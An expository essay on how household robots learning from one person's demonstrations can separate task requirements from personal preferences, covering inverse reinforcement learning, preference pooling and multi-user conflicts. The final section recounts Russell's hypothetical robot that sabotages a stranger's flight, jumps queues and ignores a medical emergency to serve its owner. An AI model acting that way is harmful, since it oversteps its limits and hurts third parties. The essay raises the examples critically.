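# Can a household robot apply one person's way of doing a task to another person?

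## What a robot learns when one person shows it a chore

In learning from demonstration, a person performs a task in front of a robot, or guides its arm through the movements by hand, and the robot works out from the recording, called a demonstration, how to do the task alone. The method suits tasks that are easier to show than to program, which covers most housework. It also lets the people who live in a home teach the robot about their own rooms and ways of doing things after the engineers have left. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) is motivated by that hope. In the study, people without robotics training taught a robot chores they chose themselves.

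A person who demonstrates a chore shows both how to do it and how they like it done, and the same recording contains both. Once the robot works for someone else, it matters which parts of the demonstration were needed for the chore and which were the first person's preferences.

Suppose Ana shows a robot how to put away clean glasses. She takes them from the rack one at a time and gently places each one upside down on the left shelf of the cupboard. If the robot then has to do the job for Ben, it is unclear which parts of her method it should keep.

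Ana set the glasses down slowly because the task requires it, since glasses must not break, whoever owns them. She put them upside down out of habit, because she likes them that way, though plenty of people store them the other way. Her choice of shelf was due to circumstance, as she would have used the right shelf if it hadn't been full that day. In Ben's kitchen, the robot should keep the requirement, replace Ana's habit with Ben's, and ignore the circumstance unless it comes up again.

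The parts aren't labeled in the recording, and other labels would fit equally well. Maybe the glasses were still wet and Ana turned them over to drain, which would make "upside down" the circumstance. Maybe she has used the left shelf for twenty years and the full right shelf was a coincidence. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists "What should we learn to imitate?" among the field's basic design questions and treats picking out the relevant aspects of a demonstration as a central challenge. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) posed part of this problem for robots that learn from video: whether the person performed an action to reach the goal, for the sake of the movement itself, or both. A circumstance is arguably harder to spot than either, because its cause may be out of view, as the other shelf would be if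 the camera filmed only Ana's hands.

Adults easily allow for the circumstances behind someone's actions, and for some years psychologists had evidence that this ability starts in infancy. Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds copied an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead while her hands were free, but were much less likely to copy her when she needed her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The infants seemed to grasp that the blanket had left her no choice. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) got the same result in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*. In their study, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were occupied. But when infants first had five minutes to get used to seeing the adult wrapped up, 11 of 15 copied her, although her hands were just as occupied.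 The researchers concluded that the blanket had simply been distracting. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found no significant difference between the two conditions (10 of 20 infants copied with the adult's hands covered, 4 of 10 with them visible). A learner can therefore appear to allow for a circumstance without doing so, and the same may be true of a robot that puts Ben's glasses on the correct shelf.

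### Copying Ana, or explaining her

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses. For the glasses, the rule might be that when the gripper holds a glass and the cupboard is open, the robot turns its wrist over, moves to the left shelf and lowers the glass slowly. The most direct way to get a policy from Ana's demonstrations is to copy her, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions from the recordings, then adjust a model, such as a neural network, until its actions differ as little as possible from Ana's in the same situations.

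No step of that procedure deals with why she did anything, so the robot learns the gentle lowering, the upside-down glass and the left shelf in the same way. Even in Ana's kitchen, a robot trained by cloning can make small errors that lead it into situations she never demonstrated, where it makes larger errors. Ben's kitchen, with its different cupboard, may be such a situation from the start.

The alternative is to look for what Ana was trying to achieve. A reward function is a numerical score that stands for what a person wants. For the glasses one could write, with invented numbers:

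score = 10 × (glasses unbroken) + 2 × (glasses upside down) + 1 × (glasses on the left shelf)

A robot with this score searches for the behaviour that earns the most points. Changing the 2 to a −2 and keeping the 10 would make the robot store Ben's glasses the right way up, without any new lesson about breakage. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate such a score from behaviour. In outline, the algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, finds the policy that would be best if the guess were right, revises the weights based on what the person did, and repeats. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a driver who crosses a city as fast as possible. A cloned policy reproduces a right turn at one particular intersection, whereas a recovered reward might favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on streets where the driver never went.

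Unfortunately the behaviour does not pin down the weights. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named this degeneracy as a key issue: for any observed behaviour there is a large set of reward functions that would make it the best thing to do. Setting every weight to zero is one of them, since every action is then as good as every other, Ana's included. And if the right shelf was full each time Ana gave a demonstration, a weight of 1 on the left shelf and a weight of 0 account for her behaviour equally well. (That one person's data cannot settle the reading is something one can prove, and the proof comes in the next section.)

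More demonstrations of the same sort may not help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The recordings would be the same whether the person didn't care about the laptop or just had too much to attend to. Standard methods treat variation as a sign of indifference and consistency as a sign that the person cares. With the glasses, that inference can also go wrong in the other direction, because if the other shelf is always full, Ana will consistently use the left one whether or not she prefers it.

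For Ana herself all this does less harm than one might expect. Suppose that her score is a weighted sum, like the one above, and that the robot's behaviour produces on average nearly the same totals as hers: as many unbroken glasses, as many upside down, as many on the left. Then her score for the robot's work is close to her score for her own, whatever her weights are. Gammelli and colleagues give the bound. Write *w* for the list of weights, scaled to a length of at most 1, and *μ* for the list of expected totals:

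|*w*·*μ*(robot) − *w*·*μ*(Ana)| ≤ ‖*μ*(robot) − *μ*(Ana)‖

So the robot can satisfy Ana without anyone knowing which interpretation of her behaviour is correct. If we replace her weights with Ben's, the inequality still holds as long as the kitchen is the same, but it guarantees only that the robot will serve Ben about as well as Ana would if she put his glasses away her way. That guarantee is of little use to him if he wants his glasses the right way up and she stores them upside down.

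### What people have preferences about

A preference here is the way a particular person likes a task done when other ways would reach the same goal. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *LIBERO-PeRM*, a benchmark for personalised robots, that a preference constrains how the robot reaches the goal and does not replace the goal. *TacStyle* (2026) likewise separates the task, such as pushing a door, from the style, such as slowly or forcefully. What counts as part of the goal depends on how the request is worded. If someone says "put the glasses away", the orientation of the glasses is a matter of preference, but adding "upside down" makes it part of the goal.

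The most familiar preferences concern where things go, which *EgoAsk* (2026) counts as knowledge specific to individual users, along with who owns what and when people use it. Other preferences concern how the robot moves. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot putting a mug on a table, where one person wants the robot to keep away from a certain part of the table and another wants the handle to face outward. Their benchmark also includes preferences that the robot must infer. If it knows only that a person likes to protect table surfaces, it should conclude that the mug belongs on a coaster. People can also prefer a certain order, as when Ana wants the glasses put away before the plates. *PARAssist* (2026) cites a robot that learned a person's preferred sequence of steps by watching that person do part of a shared job, such as making a pizza.

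People also differ over whether the robot should do the task at all. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults about 173 household tasks. One participant trusted the robot to follow a recipe when mixing batter for a birthday cake, while another was particular about cooking and preferred to do it alone. One person wanted the robot to water the plants on weekdays but only give a reminder at weekends. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Five people are too few to show how common these preferences are, but their answers show that a person may not want a robot to do a task, however well it can do it. Ben, for example, might enjoy putting away his own glasses.

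Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 young adults in the United States to imagine four robots, which differed in whether they acted on their own and in who programmed or steered them. In risky situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants gave more priority to robots that kept them in control. They also rated how in control they would feel with each robot on a five-point scale. Ratings were about 0.9 points lower when the robot acted on its own and about 2 points lower when a third party was involved. A robot that learned from the participant's own demonstrations rated well, behind only the one that the participant steered directly. The participants only imagined these robots, and the third parties were manufacturers and hired operators. Still, for Ben, a robot that learned from Ana's demonstrations is one that somebody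 else programmed, and he may object to that even when he agrees with where it put the glasses.

### Separate homes and a shared home

So far Ben could live anywhere, but a good deal turns on whether he lives with Ana.

If he lives elsewhere, they can both have their way. Her glasses can stand upside down and his the right way up. The robot has to find out what each person wants, and use what it learned from Ana only where that helps.

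If Ben shares Ana's kitchen, and it has one shelf and one set of glasses, the robot can't store the glasses both his way and hers, even if it has learned exactly what each of them wants. Someone has to decide whose preference prevails or how they compromise, and the data on their preferences can't justify a rule for settling such conflicts. Recording which glasses are Ben's removes some of the conflicts, because the robot can treat those as he likes, but it doesn't settle how to divide the shelf.

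Research on personalised robots does not always distinguish between serving one user and serving several. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots that meet obstacles mid-task, covers both a full container and a second person who tries to give the robot orders. Either way, it prompts a language model to study five past cases and choose the option that best fits "the user's preference", in the singular. That is reasonable if the second person is a visitor, but much less so if it is Ben in his own kitchen. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) focuses on conflicts between users.

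A shared home also makes a demonstration harder to interpret, because what looks like a circumstance may result from another person's preference. In Ana's recording, the right shelf may have been full because Ben keeps his plates there.

### Three ways to fail

The robot can impose Ana's habit on Ben, and by default it will if it simply copies what Ana showed it. This may go unnoticed for a long time because the glasses are intact and in a cupboard, so the robot will pass any test of task success. Only a separate score for how well the robot follows Ben's preferences would reveal the problem.

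A robot trained on two people's demonstrations can average them. Suppose engineers train a simple policy on both sets without recording who gave which. If the policy minimises the squared error between its own wrist angle and theirs, and half the glasses were upright and half upside down, the best angle is halfway between, and the glass ends up on its side. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, produced a similar result in a simulated maze. Their simulated users wanted the robot to go to different places, and a standard reward model, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing, led it to a goal that suited none of them. In a simulated tabletop task, the standard methods picked one of the two preferred locations at random. Where most of the simulated users agreed, the standard model learned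 the majority's preference and ignored the minority's.

The robot can also treat everything it learned from Ana as personal to her and have Ben teach it from scratch. This respects Ben's preferences but makes more work for him. *PARAssist* notes that personalised systems often need users to supply examples of their preferences explicitly, and Patel and Chernova calculated that their participants would have had to write about 76 rules for every 100 situations to state their wishes in full. Their own system works with 40 pieces of feedback and trains on no other user's data. It still relies on a shared skill, because a general language model first rates properties such as how fragile an object is, and the system uses those ratings for every user. It then learns the personal component from each user's feedback.

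*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) similarly separates a robot's requests to be taught a skill from its requests for a preference. A robot that can already handle glasses only needs to ask Ben for his preference, perhaps with a single question about which way up they go. Without that separation, he has to demonstrate the whole chore, which he can't do if he wanted a robot because he can no longer reach the shelf.

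## Theory: what one person's behaviour can reveal about another's wishes

Before a robot can ask Ben only for his preference, it has to know which part of what it learned from Ana was hers. Write R_u for the reward function of user u, and split it into two terms:

R_u = R_shared + P_u

The shared term scores what holds for every user, such as keeping the glasses whole. The personal term scores whatever user u adds to that. Now suppose that the robot has watched Ana for so long, in so many situations, that it knows her total score exactly. It still cannot work out the two terms. Take any function g of what happens in the kitchen, add it to the shared term and subtract it from the personal one:

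(R_shared + g) + (P_Ana − g) = R_Ana

The total is unchanged, so the best way to behave does not change, and every recording of Ana is exactly as probable as before. So no amount of her data can distinguish one g from another.

The choice of g greatly affects Ben but does not affect Ana. In the earlier example, Ana's score gave 10 points for unbroken glasses, 2 for upside down and 1 for the left shelf. The table splits those weights in three ways and shows what the robot would do for Ben if it knew nothing about him and set his personal term to zero.

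| Shared weights (unbroken, upside down, left) | Ana's personal weights | Result for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | His glasses stay whole and end up either way round, on either shelf |
| 10, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | The robot treats him as a second Ana |
| 0, 0, 0 | 10, 2, 1 | The robot gains nothing by keeping his glasses whole |

All three splits fit Ana's recordings perfectly. A human reader picks the first row using knowledge about glass and other people that the recordings don't contain.

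The robot is also uncertain about Ana's own reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a "potential", a set of bonuses attached to situations. These bonuses cancel out because the person gains one on entering a situation and gives it back on leaving. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each method of inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs its own principle for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell originally chose the reward under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Seeing Ana in new situations also removes some of the uncertainty. For example, once the right shelf is empty, she will show whether she favours the left one. But new situations don't help the robot separate her personal preferences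 from those she shares with other people, because it is still observing only Ana.

### One glass from Ben

Suppose Ana's demonstrations have two possible explanations, which start at even odds. Either everyone wants glasses upside down, or Ana does and other people may want them either way. For each new observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the observation's probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Both explanations give Ana the same chance of turning a glass over, so each new demonstration of hers multiplies the odds by 1. After a hundred more, the odds are still even, so the demonstrations have improved the robot's predictions about Ana but not about anyone else.

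Then Ben puts away a glass. Suppose he has a 0.95 chance of placing it upside down under the first reading, allowing for slips, and a 0.5 chance under the second. If he places it upside down, the odds move to 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1 in favour of "everyone". If he places it the right way up, they move to 0.05/0.5, or 10 to 1 against. A single glass from Ben shifts the odds between the two readings, which a hundred from Ana couldn't do, and it shifts them much further when it contradicts the general claim than when it agrees.

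A second glass from Ben is worth less than the first. If people do differ, he presumably has a habit of his own and will repeat it. Glasses from other people keep their full value: if Ben and two neighbours all place theirs upside down, the odds reach 1.9³, about 6.9 to 1, and with ten people they reach about 613 to 1. (The probabilities are invented, and the sum treats the people as independent, which three members of one family would not be.)

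The even starting odds are also an assumption. A robot trained on many kitchens might start at 5 to 1 for one of the readings, and might be right about Ben before it meets him. The argument still holds, because those odds come from earlier recordings of how people other than Ana behaved.

### What more users settle

Once the robot has data from both Ana and Ben, it can learn how they differ, which no choice of g affects. The shared term cancels:

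R_Ana − R_Ben = P_Ana − P_Ben

This assumes that the two scores are on the same scale. Behaviour doesn't guarantee that, since doubling all of Ben's weights would leave the best behaviour for him unchanged. The shared and personal terms are still not uniquely determined, because adding g to the shared term and subtracting it from every personal term leaves each person's total reward the same. Choosing them therefore requires a convention, and a common one is to make the personal terms average zero across users, so that the shared term is the average reward.

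Under that convention, the split between shared and personal weights depends on who is in the sample. Suppose Ana's weight on upside-down glasses is 2 and Ben's is −2. The shared weight is then 0, Ana's personal weight is 2 and Ben's is −2. If two neighbours join the sample, each with a weight of 2, the shared weight rises to 1, Ana's personal weight falls to 1 and Ben's falls to −3, although neither has changed their mind. Their total weights are the same, so the robot treats them as before. The change in the shared weight matters when a fifth person arrives about whom the robot knows nothing, because the robot uses the shared weight as its first guess.

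Averaging across people can also make a shared habit look like a requirement. If engineers recruit only people who store glasses upside down, the shared term will include that habit along with keeping the glasses unbroken, and nothing in the data will mark the habit as optional. To find out whether it is, someone has to ask if the job would count as done with the glasses the right way up. *TacStyle* avoids the problem by defining task and style in advance and attaching a description of the style to every demonstration. This division is also a convention, but the researchers chose it by thinking about the task rather than by averaging.

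Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, modelled each demonstrator's reward as a shared task reward plus a weighted personal "strategy" reward, with a separate neural network for each. Their convention for dividing the reward was to penalise the strategy networks for large outputs during training, so whatever the shared network can represent tends to end up there. They justified this by assuming that demonstrators care more about completing the task than about their style. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a moving cart, with 20 strategies, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, against 0.51 for a standard method that assumes a single aim. For a simulated hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89.

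However, those simulations had a true split to find, because Chen and colleagues had produced the demonstrations by adding a bonus for diverse behaviour to a known task reward, and their method was designed to find that structure. They also had ten students guide a robot arm through table tennis strokes, from which the robot learned to hit 83% of the balls fed to it. Nobody knows the true split for the students, and their strokes were not preferences anyway, since the researchers had told them which stroke to use. A different penalty could have given a different split. For the four people above, penalising the square of each personal weight pulls the shared weight to the mean, 1, while penalising the absolute size of each personal weight pulls the shared weight to the median, 2.

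### How far to move from the average towards Ben

Which way up a glass goes is an either-or matter, but many preferences come in degrees, such as how high the glasses should stand. For these, statisticians use a hierarchical model, which has two layers. In the upper layer, each person's preferred height is a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, so τ measures how much people differ. In the lower layer, each example that a person gives is their preferred height plus noise with standard deviation σ, which covers carelessness as well as circumstances like a full shelf. After a single example x from a new user, the best estimate of that user's preferred height is

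estimate = μ + w × (x − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

It lies between the population mean and the user's own example, and w is the fraction of the way.

Suppose the mean is 100 cm, σ is 10 cm, and Ben puts a glass at 120 cm. If people differ by τ = 10 cm, then w is one half and the estimate is 110 cm. If τ is only 2 cm, then w is 4/104 and the estimate is 100.8 cm. In the second case, the model attributes nearly all of the extra 20 cm to chance, because a miss that large, though unusual, is far more likely than a true preference for 120 cm.

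With n examples from Ben, σ² in the formula becomes σ²/n, so his own data eventually outweigh the population mean. How soon again depends on τ. Ben has to give one example for his data to count as much as the mean if τ is 10 cm, and 25 if τ is 2 cm. Giving 25 examples is slow, but when τ is 2 cm the mean is within 4 cm of what 95% of people want, so relying on it in the meantime does Ben little harm.

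The formula has no term for Ana. Her data help the robot estimate μ, τ and σ, but once it knows those, her shelf height does not improve its prediction of Ben's. If the robot has met no one else, the natural guess for Ben is Ana's own height. Even if the robot knows her preference exactly, the typical error of that guess is √2 × τ, or about 14 cm in the first case and 3 cm in the second. For any preference that fits this model, whether the robot can use Ana's preference in place of Ben's therefore depends on the size of τ.

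The robot can't learn τ from Ana alone. Her examples average out at her preferred height, and their scatter gives σ. If her preferred height is 120 cm, everyone's may be about 120 cm, or people may range widely around 100 cm, with Ana at the high end. Adding a second person allows a first, very rough estimate of τ. With m people, the standard error of an estimate of τ² is √(2/(m − 1)) times the true τ², even if the robot knows each person's preference exactly. Reducing that error to 50% of the true value takes nine people, and reducing it to 20% takes 51.

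The robot also has to keep track of who gave which example. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved this for choices between two options. Suppose half of all anonymous answers favour upside down. People may hold firm and opposite views, they may all lack a stable view and answer at random, or they may not mind and pick one only because the form doesn't let them say so. The anonymous answers look the same in all three cases, so no test based on them can reliably tell the cases apart.

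Asking the same person twice helps distinguish firm views from random answers. If views are firm, two different people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. If people answer at random with equal odds, both disagreement rates are one half. With the answers coded as +1 and −1, the gap between the two rates is always half the variance that comes from lasting differences between people. A "don't mind" option measures the share of people without a preference. Saravanan and colleagues care about these distinctions because the right response is to personalise if views are firm, average out the noise if they aren't, and ask further or hold back if many people have no preference. A household robot is well placed to collect repeated answers, since it meets the same people every day.

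The normal distribution is a poor model when people fall into distinct groups, as they may over which way up a glass goes. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a society as having one shared "grounding", which fixes how to judge an outcome by each value, along with several value systems and a rule that assigns each person to one of them. If how Ben places one glass suggests that he belongs to Ana's group, the robot can apply to him other things it has learned about that group, including from Ana. Models that infer a user vector extend this idea from a few groups to a continuous range.

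### What pooling does

Pooling means training one model on everybody's data without recording who provided what. When the data are demonstrations, the model can learn an average that suits nobody, like the glass on its side in the earlier example. Researchers have worked out exactly what the model learns from comparisons, where people choose the better of two results.

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, whose applications, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, run from sports analytics to machine learning. It gives every option a utility u, and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

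P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

When two options have equal utility, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Engineers then look for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula describes one somewhat inconsistent person, so when engineers fit it to choices pooled from several people, it treats the differences between them as one person's inconsistency.

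Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when choices depend on "hidden context", the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule. Their term covers anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over the other options, so it reflects how often people prefer the option but not how strongly.

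Suppose a robot can store the glasses on the top shelf (option A) or a lower one (option B). For 60% of people, A is 1 point better because the kitchen looks tidier. The other 40% can hardly reach the top shelf, and for them A is 10 points worse. On average, A is 3.4 points worse (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). But if everyone picks what they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model estimates A's utility as log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. A robot that maximises this estimated utility will use the top shelf, even though it is worse on average.

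The example works only if people choose without error, as they do in the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. If each person chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, the 60% pick A only 73% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, and the 40% almost never pick it. A's share of choices drops to 44%, and the pooled model favours B. People who choose less reliably therefore reveal more about how strongly they feel. The worst-case analysis in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) is consistent with this. Its best guarantee still allows average utility to fall short by a factor of roughly β/2, where β increases with how reliably people choose what they prefer.

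With three or more options, the ranking also depends on which ones people compared. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two types of user in which a third option makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. Raising that share to 4% reverses the model's order of the other two, even with unlimited data. In another case, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third mildly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but the pooled model picks medium, which beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. A model pooling people's preferences among a low, a middle and a high shelf could pick the middle one in the same way.

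Pooling can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option (with a mild condition on the distribution's shape). Small, unsystematic differences in taste may come close to meeting these assumptions. The top-shelf example doesn't, because the people who dislike the top shelf dislike it far more than the others like it. In general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are.

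Extra information can fix this, and a household robot could easily collect some of it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, asked how many times one must repeat a question to the same person to rank options correctly by average utility. If the smallest gap between two options is Δ, the number of repeats grows only with log(1/Δ), so halving the gap adds a constant number. With their naive first method, it grows with 1/Δ². Online platforms struggle to get even the smaller number. In January 2024, the chatbot comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

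Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate a group's average preference from one anonymous answer per person and the time each answer took. In their psychological model, evidence builds up until it crosses a threshold, so people with stronger preferences answer faster. The estimate converges to the true average preference, provided that everyone has the same threshold. That may hold for people at a screen, but in a kitchen Ben may answer slowly because he is busy cooking, not because his preference is weak.

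Knowing which group a person belongs to also helps. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) used coffee ratings to compare a method that takes account of group membership with a pooled version of the same method. For the worst-served group, the distortion (the factor by which the result falls short of the best possible, where 1 is perfect) was 1.093 with groups and 1.227 without.

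Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a model that gives each option a range of utilities instead of a single number. When they mixed ratings of how helpful a chatbot's answers were with ratings of how harmless they were, the answers accounted for 0.53 of the variation, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the two kinds of rating alone. A wide range is a warning that something is missing from the data, but for the reason Saravanan and colleagues give, it can't show whether people differ from one another or are each inconsistent.

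### Wishes and mistakes

All of this assumes that people act on their preferences, apart from some random noise. Often they don't, and laboratory studies have found people demonstrating a task in a way they would not want the robot to copy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a robot could learn if it made no assumption about how rational people are. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into behaviour, p(R), and contains the person's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

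Ana, for example, puts her glasses upside down. She may want them that way, she may want them the right way up and get it wrong every time, or she may want nothing at all and just follow a routine.

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify a person's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program for "do what Ana does, and want nothing" is hardly longer than a program that only reproduces her behaviour, and no explanation of that behaviour can be much shorter. One can also take any sensible explanation and put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. The new explanation describes a person with the opposite preferences who always acts against them, but it is only a few symbols longer and predicts the same behaviour.

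Having more users does not help here, although it does help to separate the shared part of a reward from the personal part, at least once someone has chosen a convention. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that the result still holds if the learner knows the behaviour of every human being. If everybody keeps their best glasses at the back of a high shelf, that alone doesn't show whether people like them there or are all making the same mistake.

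One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where relying on simplicity works well. A physicist could split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions just as arbitrarily, for instance by writing the whole history into the initial conditions and leaving the laws with no role. A possible answer is that physicists mostly want to predict, and the robot can predict Ana perfectly without separating her preferences from the rest of her behaviour, but it needs that separation to decide what to do for her.

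Another objection is that the sensible explanation may not be more complex than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, arguing that human biases are intricate. But the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might itself work by way of human wishes and errors, which would make the sensible explanation the simplest. This seems right, but the version with the minus signs would still be only a few symbols longer, so simplicity would give only weak grounds for choosing between a preference and its opposite.

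Armstrong himself does not treat the theorem as a reason for general scepticism. The learner needs some assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which he and Mindermann call normative because observation cannot supply them. In his optimistic scenario a few labelled examples are enough, because they allow the learner to make sense of everything that people have written about wants and errors. In his pessimistic scenario preferences and biases are so entangled that the learner goes wrong as soon as it leaves the examples behind. Which scenario holds may vary with the subject. For glasses in a cupboard, it is probably safe to assume that people mostly get what they want and that Ben means what he says when the robot asks him. (Formally his answer is just more behaviour, and the theorem covers it too.)

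Knowing how a person errs can even help reveal what they want. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their path does not reveal their preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) studied learning such biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann viewed a similar approach favourably, in which the model of the planner starts close to rational and then adapts to the behaviour, although this starting point is itself a normative assumption.

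### A different wish or a worse demonstrator

When Ben does a task differently from Ana, a learner can conclude that he wants something different, or that he wants the same thing and is worse at achieving it. Several recent methods for learning from many demonstrators assume the second. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models every demonstrator as a mixture of one optimal and one suboptimal way of behaving, in proportions that depend on their skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also assumes a single true reward, and keeps only the candidate rewards under which each demonstrator comes reasonably close to the optimum. Both methods make sense for learning how to carry a tray of glasses without dropping it. But if Ana and Ben differ over which way up the glasses go, both methods would treat one person's habit as a lack of skill.

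*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert a trust parameter, which multiplies the difference in shared reward between two options and can be negative for someone who reliably picks the worse one. If the only issue is the orientation of the glasses, this model can fit Ana and Ben's behaviour perfectly by treating Ana as reliable and Ben as always wrong. It fits equally well with the roles exchanged, because the data determine only the product of trust and reward difference, which stays the same when both change sign. The reversed explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also arises in a practical method.

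Differences between people can also help identify a reward they share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who want the same thing but look ahead by different amounts. Earlier work had shown that optimal behaviour at two known horizons can determine the reward up to a constant. But if the learner assumes the wrong horizons, the true reward may not be among those that fit the observed behaviour.

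Other methods let people's aims differ and share something else, such as the criteria behind those aims. In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each expert a list of rewards, one for each criterion, and penalise differences between the experts' lists. The experts can then share criteria but weight them differently. Ana and Ben, for example, would agree about which glasses are upside down but give that criterion opposite weights. The robot needs only a new person's weights, so the method can transfer to preferences that were not in its training data.

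If the robot has to learn the criteria as well as the weights, some of the earlier ambiguity returns. It can double a criterion and halve everyone's weight on it, or replace two criteria with their sum and difference and adjust the weights to match, and still predict the same behaviour. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, guarantee that their method recovers the weights, but only by assuming that a single set of weights governs the choices and that the options people compare differ in every possible direction. The second assumption can easily fail in a home. If Ana and Ben both always put upside-down glasses on the left shelf and upright ones on the right, no comparison separates orientation from position, and the robot can only guess what to do for a third person who wants upright glasses on the left.

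## Arguments about whose preferences the robot should follow

Even a robot that knew Ana's and Ben's weights exactly would need a rule for the one shelf they share. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several such rules, mostly for larger problems such as public policy or very powerful AI. A kitchen is still a fair test of them, because neither person has bad intentions, both have a reasonable claim, and the robot can't avoid choosing a place for the glasses.

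### Serving one person

The simplest rule is for the robot to obey its owner and ignore everybody else. Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls such a machine "loyal AI" and argues against it with stories about a woman, Harriet, and her robot, Robbie. In one, Harriet has a dinner and a meeting at nearly the same time, so Robbie delays the other person's plane by causing a computer fault, which Harriet would object to only if she cared about other people. Making her liable for the damage, as most American states do with owners of dogs that bite, would mainly give Robbie a reason to avoid getting caught. Robbie could also behave badly within the law, for example by pushing in at the supermarket checkout, or by walking past someone having a heart attack because Harriet's ice cream is melting. Russell thinks people don't exploit most such loopholes, either because they understand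 the morals behind the rules or because they aren't ingenious enough to find the loopholes.

The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Russell's Human Compatible*, replied that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for cheating and act together to discourage it, and clever robot servants will cause no more trouble than clever human ones. That may be right about supermarkets, but it doesn't help Ben. If the household has one robot and Ana owns it, no second robot is there to take his side. (If he buys his own, the two robots can spend the day turning the same glasses over.)

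There are good arguments for having the robot favour its owner, and Russell makes one himself. He imagines Harriet coming home hungry to a robot that gives everyone's preferences equal weight. It tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves. Russell argues that nobody would buy such a robot, so it needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Hanson objects that giving Harriet any extra weight could bring back the stealing and queue-jumping. Obeying one person also makes it clear who is responsible. If the robot obeys Ana and breaks Ben's favourite glass, Ben knows to complain to her, and she can't blame a formula that combines their preferences.

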